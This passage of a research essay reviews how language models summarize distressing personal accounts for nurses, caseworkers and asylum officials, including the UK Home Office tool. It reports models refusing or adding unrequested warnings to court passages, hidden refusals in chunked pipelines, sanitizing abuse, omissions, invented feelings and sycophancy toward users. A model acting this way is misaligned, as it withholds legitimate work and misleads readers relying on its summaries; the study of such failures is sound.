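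A summarizer can't safely correct for this by adding distress to the summary. Van Doorn and Kunst cite research in which anger made people seem untrustworthy. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* pooled 55 results from five decades and found a small tendency to think less of victims when, for example, they suffered more. The older studies used more vivid material and reported larger effects, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this finding. The word "sobbing" might make one reader more sympathetic to the woman and another less.

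In a summary of a typed message, "calm" is a guess based on punctuation and sentence length. The woman writes in short, even sentences, which could come from composure, exhaustion or a habit of hiding her feelings. Even an interviewer who calls her calm is mixing what they saw with an idea of how she ought to have behaved.

Leaving out a word about a claimant's demeanor is safer than including it with a warning to disregard it. In *The Effect of an ‘Appearance, Presentation and Demeanour’ Instruction*, Evans Cameron, Rehaag and Friesen (2025) tested a similar warning on 275 people playing refugee decision-makers. A written instruction not to rely on the claimant's appearance, presentation and demeanor had no significant effect on whether participants believed the claimant. They only mentioned those things less often when they explained their decisions, which in a real case would make a decision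 based on them harder to appeal. Evans Cameron and colleagues note that the UK Home Office already forbids its officials to judge credibility by a claimant's general demeanor, so its tool for summarizing asylum interviews has no good reason to describe it.

Clinicians sometimes need to know how a person behaved while speaking, since a patient who speaks very slowly and doesn't react to bad news may be ill. In the United States, a note of the speaker's demeanor can also help get her statement admitted in court. For both purposes, a description such as "The nurse noted that she spoke quietly and did not cry" is more useful than an adjective.

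### When someone tells the story differently

Suppose the woman had written to the clinic a month earlier that the pain began last year. A summarizer comparing the messages would notice that she now says it began about three years ago. Many officials would count this against her. *Untested assumptions* describes a study of the Swedish Migration Board, in which looking for contradictions between interviews was the most common rule of thumb.

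Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, tested the assumption behind that rule. They interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees twice, between 3 and 32 weeks apart. All already had permission to stay in the UK and had not needed to tell their stories to get it, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. At the first interview, each described one traumatic and one ordinary event, answered 15 set questions about each, and rated every detail as central or peripheral to the experience. At the second, they answered the same questions.

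Every participant's account changed between interviews. For every 100 details in the first interview, an average of 32 were changed or new in the second, and one person's rate was 65. Peripheral details changed more than central ones. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews (a correlation of 0.70), while the others showed no such pattern. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group and later said they had been "badly beaten". Herlihy and colleagues suggest that his mood may have differed between the two interviews.

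The study was small, and the researchers had not predicted the result about delay, which they say could be due to chance. It also had no comparison group of people making up a story, so it can't show whether liars contradict themselves more often. But it shows that people with no reason to lie routinely contradict themselves, and that the most traumatized may do so most when a case takes a long time. Similarly, *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* reports that consistency and accuracy are not strongly related in eyewitness accounts.

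Some differences have causes other than memory. Professionals interviewed by the Helen Bamber Foundation (2023) said that asylum seekers may mention something only when an interviewer asks about it directly, or may leave it out for fear of people who control them. If her husband is in the next room, the woman could easily tell a caseworker on the phone that money is no problem.

When a patient's messages differ on how long she has been in pain, the summarizer should give the nurse both versions: "In an earlier message she wrote that the pain began last year. In this one she writes that she has had it for about three years. Nobody has asked her about the difference." Writing "Patient gives an inconsistent history" would judge her, and silently choosing one version would hide something the nurse could clear up in a minute. The summarizer should report a difference only when it could change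 what the recipient does. How long the pain has lasted may affect which tests she needs, but whether she fainted before or after lunch probably won't.

The caseworker needs a fuller list of discrepancies than the nurse, because the landlord's lawyer will look for them too. If the tenant writes that she received no notice and later mentions a letter from the landlord, her own lawyer should hear about it before the hearing. A list of every discrepancy would be far more dangerous in the hands of an asylum official, who is deciding whether to believe the applicant. Discrepancies are a poor test of truthfulness, and software that could list them in seconds would make that test very easy to apply. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants* tells clinicians to raise inconsistencies with the patient, and an official should have to raise them with the applicant before relying on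 them.

### The arithmetic of flags

A summary can leave out "calm" without much loss, but a possible sign of suicidal thinking needs a flag.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 accounts, 20 of them from people at real risk of suicide. It flags 90% of those 20 (its sensitivity). It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, so it correctly leaves 95% of them unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
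|---|---|---|---|
| Real suicide risk | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No such risk | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or about 27%, are right. The model looks accurate on both of its scores, but people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If a crisis line used the same model for 1,000 people, 200 of them at risk, it would get 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 82% would be right. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore tells a clinic little unless the clinic knows how common the risk is among its own patients.

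### How well models detect risk

Recent tests on real text have given results close to the invented one. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing a language model's verdicts on them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6. The model had flagged all 6, plus 5 others, so 55% of its flags were correct. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. They describe one user who had invented a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts, which the chatbot's separate safety classifier missed when the user relied on the code alone.

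In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) studied text that teenagers had typed on their phones. Trained staff labeled 171,468 entries and found 749 related to suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found 86% of those, but only 36% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide. A word list written for teenagers also found 86%, and 57% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide. A person who mentions suicide is also not necessarily in danger. In a larger set, jokes and exaggeration made up about 20% of the suicide-related entries, while sincere statements of the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behavior made up about 15%.

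In other tests, accuracy depended heavily on the material. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, models reached 94% sensitivity and 91% specificity on invented patient journals. At those rates, a model would correctly flag about 19 of the 1,000 accounts above and wrongly flag 88, so only 18% of its flags would be correct. Kallstenius and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, without extra training, missed 32.5% of posts labeled as suicidal ideation. Catching more cases usually means raising more false alarms. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a model working from English translations found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms, while one working in Arabic found 12 and raised 3. The samples were too small to show which was better.

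The leading models of late 2026 would probably beat GPT-4o mini on all these tests. But a sentence like "Some nights I don't see the point" may not contain enough information for anyone to classify it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review from June 2026, concludes that chatbots respond adequately to questions about very low or very high risk but fail on those in between. Human methods have a poor record too. The review cites research on established clinical scales in which as few as 5.5% of the people rated as high risk had the outcome the scale was meant to predict. Neither models nor scales can reliably predict what will happen, but a flag can alert the nurse to a question that needs asking.

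### What each mistake costs

If the nurse spends ten minutes following up each flag, the 67 flags take about 11 hours, or 37 minutes for each of the 18 people at risk. A clinic could reasonably accept that, since without the flags some of the 18 would wait weeks for an appointment about something else. The 49 false flags may also do harm. A phone call about suicide could put the woman in danger if her husband answers, and a nurse who finds that three in four flags are mistaken may start to skim them. The two people the model misses may be worse off than if there were no flags at all, because a busy reader can take an unflagged summary to mean that the person is safe.

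Flagging a risk also doesn't guarantee that the person gets help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), clinicians followed up alerts from a mental health chatbot called Sona. In the second phase, 650 people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used it for 30 days. A questionnaire and a model that analyzed their conversations generated 284 alerts about 172 of them. Clinicians began trying to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average, but reached only 73 of the 172 (42%). Including a safe way to reach the person in a summary may do more good than making the detector slightly more accurate.

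The caseworker has less training and may respond to a false flag by calling an ambulance or putting off the eviction work, which could make the woman's situation worse. But the caseworker will speak to her within days because of the eviction hearing, so a missed sign wastes a good opportunity to ask. For a forum moderator, a missed sign may leave someone alone in a crisis. A false flag may lead the moderator to send police to the writer's home, or to hide the post and cut the writer off from the people who were answering.

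These consequences differ enough that the same threshold won't suit everyone. A summarizer should flag readily for a nurse, who can ask a few questions and move on. It should flag just as readily for a moderator who would respond with a private message offering help, but much less readily for one who would remove the post or call the police.

### A good flag for the woman's account

Above the summary, the nurse might see this:

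> Someone should ask her what she meant when she wrote, near the end of her message, "I still lay the table every evening as if nothing is wrong. Some nights I don't see the point." She does not explain this. She does not mention suicide or a plan, and nobody has asked her about either. Her husband goes through her phone, so whoever asks should first find a safe way to reach her.

Quoting her exact words in the flag keeps the summarizer from adding suicidal thoughts she didn't express, as some social work tools have done, and lets the nurse disagree with the summarizer's reading. The flag also includes the sentence's source and the sentence before it, because she may have been writing about the dinners.

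The chatbot states in the flag that nobody has asked the woman about suicide because a nurse could otherwise assume she was asked and said no. *Text Psychometrics* explains that counselors at Crisis Text Line, an American service, ask about suicidal thoughts, then plans, then access to means, then whether the person might act within 48 hours. The woman has answered none of these questions. If she is still in the conversation, the chatbot can ask her the first one and add her answer to the flag.

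The flag includes no diagnosis or risk level. "High risk" or "73% likely" would look like an assessment, but the model has only read a message. Glasner and colleagues treated their alerts similarly, as a reason for a clinician to call. The clinician then asked standard screening questions and, if the person answered yes to any of the first four, also asked, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?"

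Supporters of short notes would say this is too long for a warning that is probably mistaken, and would prefer "Ask about suicidal thoughts." The nurse could read that in two seconds, but would have to trust it or look for the reason. A clinic that receives very few such messages can use the longer version, but one that receives hundreds might put the quotation first and the rest behind a click.

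People who want to keep her own words would say that mentioning suicide in the flag changes her meaning. She may have been writing about a marriage, but the nurse will now read the sentence as being about death. Quoting the line about the table reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and I-PASS or any other format with a field for danger would have the same problem. The risk seems worth taking with a nurse, who can ask her what she meant.

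The objection that wording can do harm applies particularly well to this woman, because two doctors have already put her pain down to stress, and a third who sees a suicide flag may stop looking for a physical cause. The clinic could keep the flag out of the permanent summary and have the nurse ask the woman about it, then replace the flag with her answer. Softening the flag to "low mood" would not help, since that also suggests a psychological explanation.

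Anyone who thinks the account belongs to her would want her to see the flag before the nurse does. The flag might alarm her, but the chatbot could then ask whether "the point" referred to the dinners, the marriage or being alive.

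## What language models do to emotional accounts

Quoting and flagging both require a model to pick out the right sentence and convey it without making it stronger or weaker. Researchers have tested this mostly on material unlike the woman's message, such as life-story interviews, care records and court rulings. Many, like those in the Mayo Clinic study, used small models to protect confidentiality, and few have tested the leading models of late 2026 on accounts like hers.

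### The events that go missing

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small models summarize 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. This part of each interview was about 3,500 words long. The interviews covered subjects such as sexual violence, addiction and falling in love. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each summarized every interview five times.

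Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews read eight of them in full and judged the summaries. In their written comments, they repeatedly noted serious events that the models had left out or glossed over. The summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. One woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, and her summary didn't mention it. Another summary included the murder of the speaker's father, but in a matter-of-fact tone.

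A caseworker who read only the woman's summary would have no reason to ask about abuse. But the study can't show how often summaries leave out such things. The researchers had planned to ask directly about omissions, but dropped those questions because the students mistakenly believed the summaries covered the whole interview, when they covered only the life chapters. They also removed comments that rested on this mistake. The pattern remained, but it comes from remarks about eight interviews. The prompt may also have contributed. It asked the models to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list their core values, which a model could do well while leaving out a death.

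People also leave things out. *Large Language Model–Enabled Editing of Patient Audio Interviews* (2026) gives some idea of how a model compares with them. A program at Johns Hopkins Hospital records chaplains' conversations with patients or their relatives about what brings the patient joy and what staff should know. An editor then cuts each recording to about 75 seconds. The researchers compared cuts for 24 patients in neurological intensive care, made by an experienced chaplain, by medical students with an hour's training, and by GPT-4o, which chose passages from a transcript.

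A second chaplain, who didn't know who had edited which recording, rated the content. The expert averaged 4.83 out of 5, the students 3.63 and the model 3.20. The gap between the students and the model could be due to chance, and both left out similar things. The model dropped that one man was a pastor who loved to teach. A student cut the remark that a patient had "a little bit of a trust issue with the medical field", which a nurse would surely want to know. The students needed about half an hour per recording and the model less than ten seconds.

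A hospital might therefore lose little by using the model instead of a hurried trainee, but it could lose a lot by using it instead of a skilled editor. This conclusion rests on the judgments of a single rater, who had the same profession as the expert and may have shared the expert's sense of what matters. The model's task was also easier than most summarizing because it could only select passages, not reword them.

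AI summaries may be especially likely to omit facts about what did not happen. In one interview in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, a patient said he had switched antidepressants because of side effects and had never had psychotherapy or stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The human report included all of this. The AI report mostly covered the medication and dropped or broke up the rest, although a doctor planning treatment would want to know what the patient had not yet tried.

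### A drift toward neutral

The psychology students also found that the models made people's lives sound better than the people themselves had. Across the 154 interviews, the models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth as themes. In one interview, a woman recalled her parents' money troubles, her brothers' severe health problems, and feeling so overwhelmed in training for her first job that she didn't take it. Llama-3.1-8B described a happy and fairly simple childhood, followed by secretarial work at which she excelled. It left out her brothers' health problems and the job she didn't take. A model that does this might present the laid table in our example as a sign of strength, though it could equally be a sign of fear.

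Studies of other kinds of text show a weaker pull toward the positive. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labeled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases on average, though reversals between positive and negative were rare. Summaries of reviews tended to lose praise. Depending on the model, 9% to 13% of the news interviews went from negative to neutral, and 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative.

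Some of those changes may reflect borderline texts that the labeling model could have put in either category. The four summarizers, which included GPT-3.5 and an early Llama 3, are also very old now. Alessa and colleagues found another problem, which matters for long accounts: about 6% of summaries matched the beginning of the original noticeably better than the middle. A summary would probably keep the woman's pain, which she mentions in her first sentence, but it might omit her husband's control of her card and phone, which comes in the middle.

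Current products also make the tone more neutral, at least when summarizing news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, collected 41,331 summaries from the tools built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. When an article expressed anger, the tools toned it down 56% of the time, and they almost never added anger when there was none. They toned down fear less often, in 21% of the articles that expressed it, and introduced it in 12% of those that did not.

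Removing anger from a news story may only remove the reporter's slant, which is close to what supporters of softening want. In a personal account, the anger belongs to the speaker. If the woman had written "I'm furious that they sent me home twice," a summary saying that she had attended two appointments would be calm and accurate but would hide her complaint. Xia and colleagues studied only news, so we don't know whether the same tools would do this to a personal account.

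### What rewriting does to a personal story

The best evidence on recent models comes from rewriting, which keeps the text at roughly its full length. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading commercial models in March 2026. Each model rewrote every story under three instructions: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply to rewrite it.

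Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style in stories that three language models were asked to improve. Each feature moved in the same direction for all three models. Contractions fell by 31% and words such as "I" and "my" by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. One writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same thing but sounds like a prepared statement. Asking for a plain rewrite instead made almost no difference. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

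Many of these changes would not harm the woman. A summary for a nurse has to turn "I" into "she", and the nurse doesn't need the woman's contractions. Two other findings are more worrying. The rewrites used fewer words that link an event to its reason, such as "because", and more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back". The woman wrote, "I felt stupid for asking, so I stopped going." If a summarizer splits that into "She felt embarrassed. She has not attended recent appointments," the nurse isn't told that embarrassment is why she stopped going.

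A model can also add a reason that isn't in the original. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of an invented patient record stated that the doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse. In the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one. Raters in that study scored the AI summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases.

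Asking a model to keep someone's voice can backfire. One of van Nuenen's writers became worried after noticing a stranger online using the name "disgusting trash." When told to preserve the writer's voice, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and described an "almost instinctive need" to see other people doing okay. The writer had said only that they loved to keep everyone around them happy. In a case file, a sentence like "Something inside her shifted" would report a fabricated feeling, and a reader could easily mistake it for a quotation.

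Light editing can also change a person's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models often changed the writer's conclusion in essays, even when asked only to make minimal edits or correct grammar. A chatbot that tidies up the woman's message before sending it could therefore change what she says about the rent.

Medical vocabulary can also change what an account implies. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether a patient could hear any voices, and the AI scribe recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician admired the translation. It is reasonable, but it makes a casual question look like a formal assessment, and some readers take "denied" to express doubt.

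### When only the gender changes

Bias is hard to recognize in a single summary because readers can't see what the model would have written about someone else. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) therefore gave models two versions of each case, identical except for the person's gender. Rickman started with 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in a London local authority, and used Llama 3 to reverse the gender in each, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and "she" to "he". Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length.

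Four models then summarized both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The figure in LSE's press release is 29,616 pairs.) Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 dated from 2024, and the other two models from 2019. Both originals in each pair described health in the same words, so a consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more about mental health. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times against 105. Women's summaries more often contained "despite", usually to say how well someone was managing. Here are three of the pairs that Rickman gives:

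| Gemma's summary of the man | Gemma's summary of the same case as a woman |
|---|---|
| He "was treated for delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | She had "subsequent health complications" |
| He has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| He is "unable to access the community" | She "is able to manage her daily activities" |

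A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man each time. These are striking examples, though, and the average difference was only a few percent. Models also vary their wording at random, so any one pair might have come out the other way on another run, and the evidence of bias is in the totals.

Gemma left out women's problems far more often than it invented problems for men. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that didn't appear in the originals and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. A hospital that tested Gemma only for fabrication would have given it an excellent score despite these omissions.

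The originals were short professional notes, so the study can't show what Gemma would do with a person's own words. Swapping the gender could also change what a case means when it mentions domestic violence, so Rickman removed every such case, which would have excluded an account like the woman's.

Subbiah and colleagues found differences by race as well as gender, though the direction of these differences is harder to interpret. The psychology students saw racial stereotypes in 21% of the summaries that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen wrote about Black speakers, and in none of those about white speakers. One Black speaker had described growing up with few positive encounters with white people, and a model summarized this as a "hatred for white people". For all three models, the students also rated summaries about men as less faithful than those about women, and found more gender stereotypes in them.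 With only four men and four women, one unusual interview could produce much of that gap.

Using software to analyze all 154 interviews, the researchers found signs that the models added more positivity to white men's stories than to those of some other groups, whereas Gemma's summaries in Rickman's study were more positive about women. A more positive summary isn't always better for the person it describes, since Gemma's tended to understate how much help women needed. In a separate test, when the researchers told the models the speaker's race and gender, all three became less likely to list self-awareness or growth among Black men's values, even though the interviews hadn't changed.

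Newer tests mostly concern other tasks. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) changed only the names on résumés before models summarized them. Average differences between groups vanished, but some individuals' scores still changed. The summary's framing affected scores even when the scoring model could read the full résumé, so attaching the original may not cancel out a slanted summary. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of five commercial models on emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. These figures count changes in either direction, so an inconsistent model could have a high rate without favoring either gender.

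A person's identity can also affect how a model explains their distress. When *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) added a marginalized identity to messages from people in distress, models mentioned it in 17% to 25% of their replies, compared with about 2% for a majority identity. These were replies to the writer, but a model that did the same when summarizing might tell a nurse that a patient is struggling as an immigrant when the patient had written about a divorce.

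### Refusals, warnings and sanitizing

A model may also refuse to summarize a painful account. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use AI to draft summaries and translations, and many criminal cases describe sexual violence in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly downloadable models on 100 of the most severe passages from the court's public rulings, each in four languages. Of the 100 passages, 89 were about sexual offenses or minors. The table shows how often each model refused to summarize a passage and how often it added a warning to its summary.

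| Model | Refused | Added a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% |

A refusal is obvious, and the clerk can read the passage instead, but a warning is subtler. One summary called the passage "a horrific act of sexual abuse" before describing the events. "Horrific" is the model's own comment, even if few readers would disagree with it, and the request was only for a summary. Wuhrmann and colleagues note that staff may see such remarks as an attempt to influence their judgment. The same request could also succeed once and fail the next time, so a clinic learns little from one successful trial.

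Refusals become harder to see when software splits a long account into pieces. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) split hour-long interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence, then asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each piece. On average the models refused 44% of requests, most often because of graphic descriptions. A racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker wasn't using it as an insult. The software then pooled the themes it had received, so someone reading the finished list couldn't tell that the models had skipped up to 65% of some men's interviews.

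Those models have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Llama is known for being cautious, so larger systems may refuse much less. Listing themes is also a different task from summarizing. But the design flaw could affect any tool that handles an account in pieces, so the summary should list any parts the model did not process.

Sanitizing means making abuse sound vaguer or milder without refusing to describe it, as when "he raped me" becomes "she reports an unwanted experience". It may be the most dangerous of these behaviors, because the summary still looks complete to the recipient. It is also the one we know least about. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure it using three models as judges but gave up because the judges didn't agree consistently. There seems to be no published test of how the leading models of late 2026 summarize disclosures of abuse.

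### Taking the speaker's side

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context strengthens this tendency. The woman's message contains a conflict and a lot of emotion.

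If the tendency carried over into summaries, a model might drop her "maybe I am" because it counts against her, or state her account of her husband's behavior as fact. If he were the user, it might repeat his complaint about her spending and leave out the bank card. Every sentence in either summary could still be true. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes a related pattern in which models' written reasoning lists only the advantages of the answer a user prefers.

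The closest evidence comes from models explaining ambiguous social situations. In *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), eight models interpreted 604 such situations, each described by one of the people involved. Most explanations were neutral and tentative. The rest were more often negative than positive overall, but more often positive when they were about the narrator. The models interpreted narrators even more favorably when they disclosed depression or social anxiety. A summarizer with the same tendency would interpret the woman more favorably than her husband.

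A model might treat the husband and wife differently because of their gender, even if they told the same story. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) swapped the genders in 11,270 online posts about personal conflicts and found that models favored women when assigning blame. But Gemma played down women's health needs, so a model could plausibly favor a woman's account of her marriage and still understate her pain.

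All of these studies asked models for advice, explanations or verdicts. None seems to have measured whether models take the user's side when summarizing for a third party. They might not, because the summary is for a caseworker and the user isn't asking for approval. But that reason is weaker if a chatbot shows the woman a draft and asks if she is happy with it, because the chatbot is then seeking her approval. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 written disputes in which only the user's side changes. Researchers could test this by asking models to summarize the same disputes.

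The account may also change before anyone summarizes it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI model, and warns that a flattering model can change how people see a dispute. If the husband spends an hour with a chatbot that agrees with him, even a faithful summary may pass on a more one-sided story than he would have told beforehand.

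### What might cause these distortions

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the childhood abuse was left out. Developers train models to refuse or take care with certain subjects, including the sexual abuse of children, and a model might learn to avoid them even in a summary. The researchers didn't test this, and their other examples fit it poorly. Models also left out a brother's death, which safety training wouldn't normally target, but kept a murder. Small models may simply struggle to pick out what matters in 3,500 words, particularly when the prompt asks about meaning and values.

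Safety training is a much better explanation for open refusals. Wuhrmann and colleagues kept the passages the same and changed only the languages. The odds that Llama refused were more than seven times as high for translation into French as for translation into German, a difference the content can't explain. The researchers had no access to the training itself, but they think developers applied safety training unevenly across languages, which seems likely.

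Chatbots could favor upbeat prose because developers train them using human ratings. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) attributes sycophancy to this method, which teaches a model to produce answers people approve of, whether or not they are right. Raters may reward hopeful endings in the same way. But a general tendency toward cheerfulness would not explain why product reviews lost praise or why news summaries moved toward neutral. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 rewrote people's arguments and made 335 of them more negative and 211 more positive. The upbeat slant may be confined to life stories, where a prompt about meaning encourages it and the training data includes many stories of people who overcame hardship.

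Training data could also explain some of the differences between groups. Subbiah and colleagues point out that white men are overrepresented in data collected in the United States, and all three of their models stayed closer to the meaning of white men's interviews than to that of at least one other group's. None of these studies tested whether changing the training data would close the gap. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 shows that a model of that generation could avoid measurable gender bias on this task, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell how.

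Researchers have tested causes in the input more thoroughly. Changing "Mr" to "Mrs" altered Gemma's summaries, and telling a model that the speaker was a Black man altered the values it listed. Replacing "improve" with "rewrite" changed very little. Van Nuenen says the study of rewriting can't separate the effects of training data, later tuning and a product's default settings. Separating them would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, which only the developer can do for commercial models such as GPT-5.4.

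## Whether professionals catch errors in AI summaries

A summary that leaves out an assault or tones down someone's anger may do little harm if a trained reader still has the original. Governments and software companies often call this arrangement a "human in the loop", meaning a person makes the decision and the software only helps.

There is a reasonable case that professionals will catch errors in AI summaries. They have always worked from imperfect records, such as the statements that police officers write for witnesses. A doctor who was in the room can correct an AI scribe's note from memory, and a nurse who doubts a summary of the woman's message can open the message itself. If the rules also require the reader to consult the full record, a faulty summary should delay the reader by a few minutes at most. But this works only if readers do consult the record and notice what is wrong,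 as the British asylum system now depends on them to do.

### How the Home Office tool works

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who can stay in the country as a refugee. An official interviews each applicant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise the transcript for the official deciding the claim. The model is GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, so outsiders don't know what the model is instructed to include.

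The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots at the same two offices in 2024. Summaries went to 60 officials in the first pilot and 45 in the second, while 15 officials in each worked without them. Officials with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. The officials logged their own cases, so the figures may not be exact.

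Only 26 people answered the survey after the first pilot. Most said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly (77%) and wanted to keep using the tool (65%), but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey. The Home Office left out the second survey, which got six replies.

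Technical specialists checked each summary before any official saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without one. The pilot therefore gives an idea of how often the model failed, but not of whether officials would have noticed the errors. A review of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. That is reassuring about the summaries that passed the check, but it would be likely even if officials had trusted every one of them.

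None of the 11 officials interviewed after the second pilot thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people can easily be wrong about what influences them. In the refugee experiment described earlier, a warning about demeanor changed the reasons participants gave but had no measurable effect on their judgments.

### The rollout and the duty to read everything

All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026. A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would prevent them from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris, the minister responsible at the time, answered that decision makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. When asked about error rates, Norris repeated the figures from the pilot, in which specialists had checked every summary before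 use. In live use, the main protection is the caseworker's reading of the evidence and case notes.

That duty is hard to reconcile with the time saved. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers, argues that an official who must read the whole transcript to check the summary will save little or no time. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved were time officials would have spent reading the transcript.

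Officials in the pilot may have read the full document faster because they already knew its outline, but the evaluation doesn't show whether they read every page faster or skipped some. They said the summary refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim. Many of them may also have heard the story in person. In a 2025 survey of decision makers by the borders inspectorate, 73% said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews an applicant also decides the claim. Such an official is more likely to spot an error than a stranger to the case, at least while the interview is fresh.

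*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) gives reason to worry that decision makers would skip some checks of AI summaries. Of 252 decision makers, 84% thought senior managers prioritized the quantity of their output, while 2% thought managers prioritized quality. Officials typically left the job after about 11 months. In the year to October 2025, 54% of sampled decisions met the quality standard by the inspectors' count and 62% by the Home Office's, against a target of 75%. The person checking an AI summary may therefore be new to the job and behind on a target.

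These figures also weaken the case against the tool, because decisions were already poor without it. A good summary might help a tired official find a fact they would otherwise have missed. But it can't recover what the interview never captured, and inspectors found cases in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers.

### The dispute over whether the tool is lawful

The barristers first argue that the tool could lead officials to breach their duty to consider every material fact. It writes new text instead of pointing to passages in the transcript, so it may leave out a fact that matters. An official who relies on the summary may then miss that fact, and a court could overturn the decision. They also argue that if the summary contains something false, the decision could rest on a material error of fact. Both arguments depend on officials relying on the summary, which the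 Home Office says they do not do.

The barristers also argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that AI is summarizing their interviews and to see the summaries, because applicants are well placed to correct them. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that the arrival of AI had not changed this. In August 2026, the next minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants that it uses AI.

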